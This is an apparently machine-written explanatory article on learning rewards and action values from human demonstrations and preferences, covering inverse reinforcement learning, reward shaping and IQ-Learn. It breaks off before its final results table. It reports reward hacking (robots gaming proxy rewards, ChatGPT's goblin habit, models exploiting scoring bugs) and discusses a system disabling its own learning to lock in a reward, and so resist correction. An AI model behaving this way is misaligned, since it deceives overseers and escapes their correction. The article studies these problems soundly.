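# Instrumental-reward learning and value functions learned from demonstrations

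## Reward, value and what a demonstration shows

The phrase "instrumental-reward learning" has no settled technical use. Here it means a family of methods for training AI systems on what people know about how good each action is as a step towards what they want, instead of only on what they want in the end. People can supply that knowledge by demonstrating a task, praising or criticising single actions, comparing two pieces of behaviour, or approving of an action.

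The methods belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In chess, a designer can set the reward to 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, but for most tasks the reward is harder to specify. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as an example. A good driver balances many considerations, and it is difficult to state exactly how much weight each should get. A machine can still record how the driver drives. What it should learn from that record, and what it can safely do with the result, depends on the difference between reward and value.

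### A corridor of three squares

A robot stands in a corridor of three squares, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right, with a goal just past square 3. Its *state* is the square it occupies, and its *actions* are a step left and a step right. A step left from square 1 hits the wall and leaves the robot where it was. Every step scores −1, except the step into the goal, which scores 10 and ends the run. These scores make up the *reward function*, which scores what happens at a single step and expresses what the designer wants for its own sake. The robot's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. "Always step right" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin".

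The *return* of a run adds up its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1 now. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end. The corridor task ends, so γ can be 1 there and the return is the undiscounted sum.

Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), builds the other basic quantities on the return:

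- The *value function* V(s) is the return to expect from state s onwards under a given policy.
- The *action-value function* Q(s, a) is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and then following that policy.
- The *advantage* is the difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). It measures how much better or worse an action is than what the policy would do.

The best policy in the corridor is to step right every time. Under it the numbers are these:

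| Square | V | Q of stepping right | Q of stepping left | Advantage of stepping left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 7 | −2 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 8 | −2 |

From square 3, the robot immediately receives a reward of 10. From square 2 it must first take a step with a reward of −1, for a total of 9, and from square 1 it must take two such steps, for a total of 8. Stepping left from square 2 gives a reward of −1 and puts the robot in square 1, where the best it can do is 8, so the action is worth 7, which is 2 less than the best action in square 2. Bumping into the wall in square 1 wastes only one step.

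All three quantities depend on the policy. If the robot tosses a coin in every square, V drops to −1, 1 and 5 because it spends so many steps wandering. Stepping right in square 2 then has an advantage of +3, and stepping left has an advantage of −3. A positive advantage is a sign that the policy can improve. *Reinforcement Learning with Options and State Representation* (2024) states that a policy is optimal when no action in any state has an advantage above zero.

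Reward and value can conflict. The step from square 1 to square 2 is the right one even though its reward is −1. Square 3 has a value of 10, but an agent receives no reward for being there, so reading the 10 as reward earned in square 3 confuses reward with value.

In practice a system rarely has exact values, so it estimates them from experience, and the estimates can diverge from the reward. Byrnes gives a human example in *Reward Function Design*. Many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted. Their brain's reward function would score the drug as good, but their learned value function scores it as bad, and the value function determines what they do.

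### What an expert's choice leaves open

Suppose an expert in square 2 steps right. An observer who trusts the expert learns that stepping right was better than stepping left, or in symbols that Q(2, right) > Q(2, left). The expert may want to reach square 3 for its own sake, which philosophers call a *terminal* goal. Or the expert may want to reach it only because it leads to something else, as someone picks up car keys in order to drive, which they call an *instrumental* goal. The observer can't tell which from a single choice, because the expert steps right in both cases.

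The difference matters when the environment changes. If the goal moves to the left end of the corridor, a robot that has learned "right is good" will walk away from it, while a robot that has learned "the goal is good" can work out a new route. The first robot fails because action values depend on the corridor's layout as well as on what the expert wants. But action values also contain the expert's knowledge of where each action leads, which a reward function lacks, so a system that has learned good action values can act well without working out the consequences.

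*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) tries to recover the goals behind behaviour by looking for a reward function under which that behaviour makes sense, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour. Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where they began by characterising all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. There are many of these, and Martin notes in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a constant reward fits any behaviour, so an IRL method needs a further rule for choosing among them. The usual algorithms also need a lot of computation because they repeatedly solve reinforcement-learning problems. Cooke, Klyne and colleagues set out to reduce this computation in *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping* (2023).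 Because IRL produces a reward function, a system still has to plan or train to act on it.

*Preference learning* asks less of people. They do not have to be able to perform the task; they look at two pieces of behaviour and choose one. The standard method gives each piece a total R, the sum of the rewards r(s, a) over its steps, and assumes that the probability of a choice follows a logistic curve in the difference:

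P(first chosen over second) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

If two runs have equal totals, the formula gives even odds. A run that goes straight from square 1 to the goal totals 8, and a run that bumps into the wall once before setting off totals 7, so the formula predicts that people choose the straight run 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts r until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people actually made. Statisticians call this formula the Bradley–Terry model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how chatbot developers use it. They fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to score highly on that reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference version. The formula counts only the reward earned within the two pieces of behaviour being compared and leaves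 out anything the behaviour would lead to afterwards.

### Extra reward that leaves the best policy alone

An untrained robot could wander a corridor of a thousand squares for a very long time before first reaching the goal. Designers therefore often add reward for progress, a practice called *reward shaping*, but careless shaping changes the task. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, cites the standard example, a 1998 bicycle-riding agent that rode in circles to collect progress reward and never went to its goal.

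Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the bonus and gave a form that avoids them. The designer assigns every state a number, its potential Φ(s), and pays the following on top of the ordinary reward whenever the system moves from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A move to higher potential earns a bonus, and a move back down loses it. With γ = 1, a run from square 1 collects Φ(2) − Φ(1), then Φ(3) − Φ(2), then Φ(goal) − Φ(3). If the potential at the goal is zero, these bonuses add up to −Φ(1). A detour doesn't change the total, because every extra step forward cancels an extra step back. Discounting changes the arithmetic slightly but not the result. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, so a policy that was best before is still best.

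Bahrpeyma stresses that the potential must be zero at the end of a run, or at least must not depend on the last action. The original theorem also assumes a fixed potential. If designers use a learned potential that changes during training, the cancellation holds only when each step subtracts the potential of s as it stood when the learner left s and adds the potential of s′ as it stood when the learner arrived there. The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning, since a badly chosen potential can steer a learner the wrong way for a long time before it settles on the right policy. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that no other form of bonus is safe in every environment, though a designer who knows more about the environment can sometimes use one safely.

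The most important potential for learned values is V itself. In the corridor, the step right from square 1 then has a reward of −1 + 9 − 8 = 0, and the other two steps right also have a reward of 0. The steps left have rewards of −1, −2 and −2. Each step's reward now equals its advantage. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2023) prove that shaping never changes the advantages of the best policy, and that using V as the potential makes the new value function zero everywhere. A robot with the reshaped reward doesn't need to plan ahead, because the action with the highest immediate reward is also the best in the long run. An expert who cared only about the reshaped reward would behave exactly like one who wanted to reach the goal, so we cannot tell the two apart from demonstrations alone.

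### Reward hacking

Potential-based shaping lets a designer add to a correct reward without spoiling it, but it doesn't fix a wrong reward, and a reward learned from people is always somewhat wrong. The *proxy reward* is the reward that training actually uses, which may differ from what the designer intends. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores higher on the proxy while doing worse by the designer's intent, though some writers use the term more broadly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and can earn the full reward by switching off its vision.

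Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy reward is safe to optimise. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. In their example, a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner gains 1 from each clean room. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is incomplete but unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans each room or does not, because raising the proxy return never leaves the owner worse off. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, though the owner gains 1 from the former and 2 from the latter. Rounding the true values can also make a proxy hackable. Giving 1 for every room is safe if the attic,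 bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2. It is unsafe if they are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, because the kitchen is then worth more than the other two rooms together, but the proxy ranks cleaning those two higher.

Their main theorem is much stricter. If a system may follow any policy, including policies that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Even the safe proxy for the cleaning robot fails this test. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only when a coin lands heads, averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the owner's true reward. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen gets 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Training that moves the robot from the kitchen policy to the attic policy therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

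The reason is geometric. A policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of how often the policy takes that action in that state multiplied by the reward for doing so. If we plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are those frequencies, a reward function ranks the points by how far they lie in one direction. Two reward functions that disagree have different directions. Where the available policies fill a solid region, some small change of policy therefore always raises the return under one reward function and lowers it under the other. Skalse and colleagues show that considering only policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not help, since those sets still contain solid regions. If the list of policies is finite, however, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor a copy of the true ranking.

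The result counts every reversal, however small and however unlikely training is to find it, and it treats a policy with a low proxy score and excellent real results as just as much of a problem as the opposite. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. But the theorem does rule out a general guarantee. Hardly any reward learned from human data will rank every possible policy as its designers would, so safety has to come from somewhere else, such as limits on the available policies or on how hard training optimises. Skalse and colleagues recommend treating reward learning as a way to produce a policy under controlled conditions, and validating that policy before deploying it.

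A mild case from 2026 shows the mechanism in a deployed language model. Several versions of ChatGPT began to bring up goblins and gremlins. Rogero (2026) summarises OpenAI's explanation in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The company had built a reward model as a proxy for a "Nerdy" personality it wanted its AI to have. That model scored answers that mentioned such creatures above similar answers that did not, an effect nobody intended, and training then made the creatures more frequent. OpenAI used some of those answers to fine-tune newer models, which spread the habit.

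*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes other cases, in which systems exploited bugs in the code that scored their work even though they showed awareness that users did not want this. It is unsettled whether the problem gets worse as models become more capable. Rogero cites benchmark evidence for both answers, and *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), a news article, covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

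### Three uses of a learned action value

Once a system has learned from people to score actions by how good they are, its designers have to decide how to use the scores. That decision strongly affects how much damage an error in the scores can do.

The system can act on the scores greedily, which means taking the highest-scoring action in the current state with no further planning. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that the optimal policy follows directly from the optimal Q, so correct scores are all the system needs. If the scores are wrong, the system makes mistakes. For example, if a model scores stepping left in square 2 as 10 instead of 7, the robot may step left, return, and step left again, forever. No training process was optimized to find this error, which gives some protection against such failures. That protection weakens as the number of possible actions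 grows, because the highest-scoring action among millions is quite likely to be one the model overrates.

Designers can also use the scores as reward and train another system to maximize it. The learned model is then a proxy reward, so the theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies to it directly. The new system searches over whole sequences of actions, and training reinforces whatever scores well, including behavior that scores well only because the model is wrong. Even a perfectly accurate value function can mislead the system, because each value already includes future reward, which the system may be able to collect more than once.

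The remaining possibility is to use the scores as a check on a system that learns from some other reward. In the corridor, a check might block any action with an advantage below −1.5. It would let the robot bump into the wall in square 1 but stop it from stepping left in squares 2 and 3, even if its own reward favoured those steps. The system isn't rewarded for raising the check's scores, so training is less likely to push it toward their errors. It may still run into them. If its own reward favours stepping left in square 2, and the check happens to overrate that step, the check will allow it every time.

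## The proposal to learn people's subgoals instead of their final goals

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, drew the distinction behind these methods in a blog post. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, republished it in early 2019 in a series on value learning. "Value learning" here means working out what people want, not estimating V. Christiano described two extremes of what it could mean for an AI system to learn what someone wants and help them get it.

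*Ambitious* value learning aims to learn a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes. If the person died tomorrow, the system could keep pursuing their goals, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want. Over months or years, it might pursue subgoals very different from the person's own if it judged that these served the person's real wishes better.

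*Narrow* value learning tries to learn the subgoals and instrumental values a person is pursuing now. For example, the system learns that the person wants to schedule an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or to fix a particular bug without introducing new ones. It may correct what the person would recognise as mistakes, but it doesn't try to replace their short-term goals with very different ones.

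Christiano thought the ambitious target was much harder to reach. People are unsure what they want in the long run, and they give inconsistent answers even to simple questions, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's. The system would also have to extend their preferences to unforeseen technologies and to questions of population ethics. Christiano saw no clear way to do this even with unlimited computing power. *What is ambitious value learning?*, part of Shah's series, assumes unlimited computing power and data and still treats success as an open question. Where a person's preferences conflict, a narrow learner only has to do as well as a human would and make improvements that people would reliably accept.

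Christiano also doubted that the narrow kind would be enough. A sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, and people will eventually want to use those plans. A system that only fixes recognisable errors can't supply them.

He argued in its defence that some instrumental goals are very general. People want to stay in control of their AI systems, acquire resources, and better understand the world and their own wishes. A system could learn these goals and pursue them with all its ingenuity, so its users would not necessarily fall behind their competitors. It would need a robust concept of "meaningful control", but it wouldn't have to settle dilemmas on which human intuitions conflict, and it could keep asking its users questions as conditions changed. People with such assistants might also form very sophisticated plans themselves, and then they might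 need help only with each short-term step.

He also suggested that a narrow learner could help people deliberate by removing errors from their reasoning, and that the result could define what they value. A commenter on the republished post objected that human deliberation may be safe only because of the limits people face. For example, someone might wish to make themselves completely certain that God exists before thinking any further. Because they can't, they keep thinking and eventually see that the wish was a bad idea, but a very capable assistant might remove that limit.

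### What a person would want after thinking about it

Christiano's post leaves open how much thinking the system should do on the person's behalf. Wei Dai later collected clarifications of Christiano's views in *List of resolved confusions about IDA*. IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's scheme for training AI systems in repeated rounds. According to Dai, Christiano once used "short-term preferences" and "narrow preferences" interchangeably but no longer does. He usually uses "short-term preferences" to mean what the person would want to happen next if they had a long time to think about it, perhaps with help from AI assistants, which can differ from what they would say if asked now.

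A commenter on Dai's list compared this to AlphaZero, a chess-playing program. Winning corresponds to the long-term preference. The move its neural network proposes immediately corresponds to the short-term preference, and the move it would choose after a very long search corresponds to the short-term preference on reflection. A reply added that, on reflection, the program would rank each move by its true chance of leading to a win. If a win has a reward of 1 and any other result has a reward of 0, that chance is the move's action value, Q. The preferences Christiano wants a system to learn are therefore close to an action-value function, but one that reflects better thinking than the person has done.

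He wants the reflective version because users often can't tell whether they are well informed or in control, so a system can't learn how to keep them that way just by asking. But the reflective version makes it less certain that the system will accept correction. Dai points out that a system might correctly learn that its user currently wants it to accept correction, but misjudge what the user would want on reflection and resist correction as a result.

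### A definition by behaviour

Shah defined narrow value learning differently, as producing the behaviour people want in some narrow domain, without expecting it to carry over to new circumstances. The system doesn't have to represent anyone's preferences explicitly. Imitation is the simplest method that qualifies, but it limits the system to roughly its supervisor's level. Preference learning also qualifies and can exceed that level, because the supervisor only has to judge the behaviour. Shah counted nearly all work on preference learning as narrow, and most work on IRL too, since early IRL algorithms were designed to match demonstrations, not exceed them.

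The domain can be small, such as which food someone likes, or very large, such as their life goals. If the domain covered every possible situation, Shah's narrow learner would come close to an ambitious one.

Dai noticed that the two definitions seem to include different methods. Plain imitation counts as narrow value learning under Shah's definition, and so do approval-directed agents, which choose the actions their overseer would approve of. Dai suggested that neither would count under Christiano's definition, because neither is designed to learn subgoals. Shah agreed about his own definition but was unsure about Christiano's, because a sufficiently good imitator would need to learn the person's subgoals to work at all.

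The choice of method can change what a system does even in a narrow domain. Another commenter imagined a person who does X half the time and Y half the time, and a system that can reproduce X but not Y. A system that copies actions spends half its time trying Y and failing, while one that uses IRL can learn that X earns a decent reward and do only X.

### Objections and replies

Instrumental goals depend on circumstances. One commenter pointed out that people would stop valuing US dollars if they could no longer buy anything with them. After a massive devaluation, a system that had learned "dollars are good" might sell its owner's other possessions to get more of them. The robot in the corridor that learned "right is good" fails in the same way when the goal moves. Shah replied that a narrow learner won't notice such a change by default, that designers would have to work to make it do so,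 and that he knew of no literature on how. He hoped that the system could work out when it needs more data and meanwhile keep its user's options open. The commenter doubted that a narrow learner could recognise which options matter. A large multiplication table is simple to someone who understands multiplication but a long list of unrelated facts to anyone else, and keeping options open may likewise be simple only for a system that knows what the options are for.

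The same commenter thought that Shah's hopes relied on knowledge of final goals. A system could learn how much its user values each resource in familiar conditions, but to estimate the value of a new resource in new conditions, it would need at least a rough idea of what the user would do with it. Shah largely accepted this. He expected the system to learn, for example, that people don't want to die and probably prefer happiness to suffering, but not to turn this knowledge into a function that it maximises. The commenter compared such a system to a human assistant, who knows roughly what the boss wants from life but doesn't try to maximise it directly. Shah's reply answers the objection but changes the proposal, because the system now also learns something about final goals, and its safety depends on how it uses that knowledge.

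A commenter on a related post had a different worry, that a system smarter than its overseers may find their instrumental goals incoherent. Suppose someone wants to protect their savings and so decides to buy a particular bond, but the system can predict that the issuer will default. The system can't serve both goals, and "do what the person is trying to do" doesn't settle which one it should serve. The commenter suggested keeping the overseer smarter than the learner at every stage of training, or finding out how a system can pursue the instrumental goals of a weaker agent, though neither is easy. But the commenter also saw a serious problem with ambitious value learning. People's views about the far future may not yet be detailed enough to guide action, and may only take shape through long reflection. If designers had a process of reflection they trusted enough to supply those views, they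 could simply ask it which action to take.

Narrow goals also don't remove the incentive to seek power. Shah pointed out in a later post that a system maximising a narrow reward might do better, by its current estimate of that reward, if it disabled the part that learns from people. The estimate could then never change, so all the system's future actions would serve it. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that power and self-preservation are useful for many different goals. Some philosophers dispute this idea.

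In reply, a commenter proposed teaching the system that people disapprove of tampering so strongly that no gain could outweigh it. Shah found this promising, and also agreed that a system unsure of its reward has some reason to keep learning. But the commenter noted that it matters whether the system expects people to still disapprove after it has altered their brains. These were untested suggestions in a comment thread. The objection applies most strongly to a system that plans far ahead to maximise what it has learned. A system that makes greedy choices from learned action values doesn't search for such plans, though it can still copy a bad one from its teachers. Christiano's own list of useful subgoals includes acquiring resources, so a system that learned that subgoal well but learned "leave people in control" badly would seek power as a result of what people taught it.

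### Inferring one value from another

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) considers how a system that learns from behaviour could predict what people value in new circumstances. People care about far more than their behaviour shows. De Font-Reaulx, for example, does not want a scorpion in the bedroom but has never had occasion to demonstrate it. The system has to predict such values, and the more it can affect, the more of them it needs to predict. Statistics can predict people's taste in music, because millions of listeners provide data, but not their values about catastrophes that have never happened.

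People make these predictions easily. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because it would threaten things the cousin surely values, such as health. On this account most values are instrumental to more basic ones, so an observer who knows some of them can work out others. The proposed formula for the value of an outcome o is:

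V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake, and x₁ to xₙ are the other outcomes that o affects. Impact(o, x) is the expected value of how x turns out if o happens, minus its expected value if o doesn't happen. Both expected values use the probabilities that the person believes.

De Font-Reaulx's example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. Suppose flu is worth −10 to her and staying well is worth 0, and she thinks the vaccine lowers her risk of flu from 40 to 10 per cent. Her expected value is then −1 with the vaccine and −4 without it, so being vaccinated is worth 3 to her, even though she doesn't value it for its own sake. If she believed she was immune, it would be worth nothing to her. An observer can also reason backwards from the vaccination to her wish to avoid flu, and then work out what else would help her avoid it.

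De Font-Reaulx argues that IRL, as commonly used, misses this structure. It may infer that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, which confuses value with reward, and then it cannot infer her wish to avoid flu. This criticism is fair when the system's model of the world leaves out flu. If the model includes flu, IRL can consider a reward for staying well, though Miriam's choice alone isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

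The argument is conceptual and includes no test of a working system. It supports the commenter who thought that narrow learning needs some knowledge of final goals, since the scorpion prediction works only because we already know that people value their health. It also leaves the savings problem open. De Font-Reaulx asks what a system should do for someone who values smoking only because they falsely believe it is nearly harmless, but does not answer.

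### Learning explicit values from comparisons and demonstrations

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) built a system that learns values in an explicit form. The designers first name the values that matter in a domain, such as efficiency and sustainability for a car journey. The system then learns a reward function for each value, assumed to be the same for everyone in the domain, and a set of weights for each person. A person's overall reward for an action is the weighted sum of the rewards for each value.

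In their example, a route through the city centre scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability rates the city route at −5.6 and the motorway at −5.4. The driver therefore takes the motorway, even though they care more about efficiency and the city route is more efficient.

The system learns the separate reward functions from comparisons between pairs of runs. Demonstrations would not be enough, because someone who always chooses action a over b and c never shows how they rank b against c. The method uses the Bradley–Terry formula to measure how much better one run is than the other, rather than the probability that someone picks it. The system then uses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to find the weights under which the best policy acts as the person does.

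Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on two simulations, repeating each experiment ten times. In one, a firefighter in a burning high-rise balances professionalism against proximity, which here means saving as many lives as possible. The simulation has seven actions and 1,200 states. Evacuating people always serves proximity, but it may be unprofessional when the fire is intense and the building is poorly understood. After training on 10,000 comparisons, the learned reward functions ranked about 99 per cent of random pairs of runs correctly. The system then recovered the weights that six simulated firefighters gave to the two values to within 0.002.

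The other simulation used 714 road segments from Shanghai, and drivers who weighed sustainability, comfort and efficiency. From 7,000 comparisons the system learned the three reward functions almost perfectly, and its policies then matched the drivers' routes in every repetition, apart from ties. But it often got the weights wrong, as in the first three rows here:

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Random pairs ranked correctly |
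|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.409, 0.017, 0.574 | 98.1% |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% |

Faster roads also tend to use less fuel, so different weights can produce the same routes. The driver in the first row cares nothing for sustainability, but the system gave sustainability a weight of about 0.15. The error does no harm on these roads, where the system chooses exactly the same routes as the driver. But if the driver bought a car whose fuel use depended on speed differently, the system might start choosing slower routes to save fuel, which is another case of the dollar problem.

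The experiments were also easier than learning from people would be. The researchers calculated the comparisons from the true reward functions and found the weights using the simulated agents' actual policies instead of a limited set of demonstrations. They say it is unclear how far the results carry over to real data.

The method also does not learn which values are subgoals of others. Professionalism may matter to a firefighter partly because it keeps the crew alive to rescue more people, but the system treats professionalism and saving lives as separate rewards and does not represent any link between them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues propose adding a hierarchy of values in future work.

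## Learning action values from expert demonstrations

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learned reward functions first and then had to work out what behaviour those rewards imply. A system can also fit an action-value function directly to a record of what an expert did. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) shows how to do this while keeping the theory behind IRL.

The simplest way to use demonstrations is *behavioural cloning*, which trains a policy to give high probability to the expert's action in each recorded state. It needs no reward and no access to the environment, but small errors build up. If a car drifts slightly towards the verge, it is in a situation that good drivers rarely enter, so the demonstrations contain little about how to recover, and the next error is likely to be larger. IRL is meant to avoid this by learning what the behaviour achieves.

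### The two searches of classical IRL

Classical IRL runs one search inside another. The outer search chooses a reward function, and the inner search solves a complete reinforcement-learning problem to find the best policy for it. The program compares this policy with the demonstrations, changes the reward so that the expert's behavior scores higher relative to the policy's, and solves the whole problem again. In the corridor, the first guess might be a reward for standing in square 2. The best policy would keep returning to square 2, while the expert walks straight through it to the goal, so the outer search would lower that reward.

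An expert who never makes a mistake reveals which action is best in each state but not by how much. *Maximum-entropy* IRL therefore assumes an expert who chooses slightly at random and makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. It measures the randomness of a policy by its entropy H and looks for the reward function r that maximises

(expert's return under r) − max over policies π of (return of π under r + H(π))

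The second part is the highest return any policy could achieve under r, including a bonus for randomness. A reward function scores well if no policy beats the expert by much. Most versions also subtract a penalty for large rewards.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), introduced in 2016, runs the two searches side by side. One neural network learns to tell the learner's steps from the expert's, while the learner trains to make them harder to tell apart. This avoids solving a full problem for each guess, but Garg and colleagues note that this kind of training is often unstable and sensitive to small implementation details.

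### One search over action values

An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. Garg and colleagues turn this relation round to recover the reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

If chance affects where the action leads, V(s′) is an average over the possible next states. This *inverse Bellman operator* recovers the rewards from the corridor's table of values, where γ is 1. Stepping left from square 2 has a Q of 7 and leads to square 1, which has a value of 8, so the reward is 7 − 8 = −1. Stepping right from square 3 has a Q of 10 and ends the run, so the reward is 10. Anyone who knows where the actions lead can therefore calculate the rewards from a table of action values.

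It also contains the policy. The slightly random expert of maximum-entropy IRL chooses actions with probability

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b)

where the sum runs over all actions b available in s. This formula is called a *softmax*. The matching value function is V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, b), a smoothed version of the highest Q in the state. Language models tuned on people's preferences obey a similar formula.

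Since each Q gives exactly one reward function and one policy, the inner search is unnecessary. IQ-Learn adjusts Q alone to maximise

E_expert[r − r²/(4α)] − (1 − γ) E_start[V(s₀)], with r = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

E_expert averages over the expert's steps, with later steps counting for less, and E_start averages over starting states. The objective rises when the expert's steps have a high implied reward. The squared term keeps that reward from growing without limit, more strictly when α is small. The last term subtracts the most any policy could earn from the start, including the bonus for randomness. Classical IRL makes the same comparison, but here only one function is unknown.

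Garg and colleagues proved that the objective has a single peak, so training doesn't require two competing networks, which might fail to converge. The proof covers finite tables of states and actions, but not neural networks. In tasks with continuous actions, such as the forces at a robot's joints, the program also can't add up exp Q over every possible action, so it trains a separate policy network to approximate the softmax and alternates between improving Q and improving the policy. Adding IQ-Learn to a standard program for learning Q takes fewer than 15 lines of code.

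### What an 88 per cent choice settles

Suppose an expert in some state picks action a 88 per cent of the time and action b 12 per cent. Under the softmax, the ratio of the two probabilities is exp(Q(a) − Q(b)). The ratio here is about 7.3, so Q(a) is about 2 higher than Q(b). But the values could be 10 and 8, or −5 and −7, because adding the same number to both doesn't change the probabilities.

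The demonstrations determine the advantages but not the level of V in each state. In this model log π(a | s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s), so actions a and b have advantages of about −0.13 and −2.1. Both are negative because V includes the bonus for randomness.

The telescoping sum behind reward shaping shows what settles it. Along the expert's runs, the differences V(s) − γV(s′) add up to the value of the starting state, so the objective can be rewritten as

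E_expert[Q(s, a) − V(s)] − E_expert[r²]/(4α)

The first term is the average log-probability of the expert's actions, which is what behavioural cloning maximises. Only the penalty on large rewards depends on the level of Q. If the choice between a and b ends the run, for example, each action's reward equals its Q, and the penalty moves the level until the expert's average reward is zero. When the penalty is weak, this puts the two values near 0.24 and −1.76. The level reflects the designers' preference for small rewards and gives no information about the expert.

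In a longer task, the penalty also connects neighbouring states, because the implied reward of a step depends on the value of the next state. IQ-Learn therefore differs from copying in that it uses the environment's dynamics. The difference is greatest when the learner can act in the environment during training. About half of the training samples then come from its own attempts, and training lowers the implied reward of those steps while raising that of the expert's steps. An action that leads back to states the expert visits gets a high Q because those states have high values, even if no demonstration contains that action. The learner can therefore return from the verge without having been shown how.

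### Which rewards fit the behaviour

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that behaviour places no constraint on the level in each state. If an expert is slightly random and we know its exact choice probabilities, we can choose any value for each state, and exactly one reward function will produce those values and that behaviour. The corridor has three squares and two actions, so its reward function consists of six numbers. The expert's policy supplies only one independent number per square, because the two probabilities add up to 1. That leaves three numbers free, however many demonstrations we collect.

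Observing an expert in a second environment can show whether they value an action itself or where it leads. Suppose action a leads to room X and action b to room Y, and an expert picks a 88 per cent of the time. The expert may like a itself or prefer being in X. If the doors are swapped so that a leads to Y and b to X, an expert who switches to b was choosing the room, while one who still prefers a likes the action. Cao and colleagues proved that two experts with the same reward function are usually enough to determine it, up to an added constant, if they act in sufficiently different environments or discount the future differently. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyses these conditions, including the case of experts who share an environment and differ only in their discounting.

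Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compared how much different kinds of data reveal about the reward function. In a known environment, exact Q-values would determine the average reward of every action. The policy of a slightly random expert reveals less, because it also leaves any potential-based shaping undetermined. The policy of a perfectly optimal expert reveals even less, since it is consistent with any reward function that has the same best actions.

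This ambiguity is harmless if a system only needs a good policy for the same environment, because all the candidate rewards lead to the same behaviour there. It matters when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues proved that if rewards may depend on the state an action leads to, the data can leave the average reward of an action unconstrained wherever the new environment works differently. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't hold for rewards that depend only on the state and the action.

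Even those simpler rewards can transfer badly. The corridor reward reshaped with V also fits the expert, but it penalises only steps to the left, so a robot that maximises it keeps heading right even after the goal moves to the left end. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the rewards IQ-Learn recovers depend on the environment's dynamics and can't simply be reused elsewhere.

All these results assume that the expert chooses by the softmax rule. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, points out that human data differ observably from what such simple models produce. If someone picks action *a* 88 per cent of the time out of habit, the formula will still give *a* a value that is higher by 2. This may not matter for imitation, where the learned values only have to reproduce the behaviour, but it matters a great deal if the aim is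 to find out what the person wants.

### The original experiments

Garg and colleagues tested IQ-Learn on simulated robots that learn to run or walk, giving each method a single demonstration. Higher scores mean better movement by the simulator's own reward, which the learners never saw:

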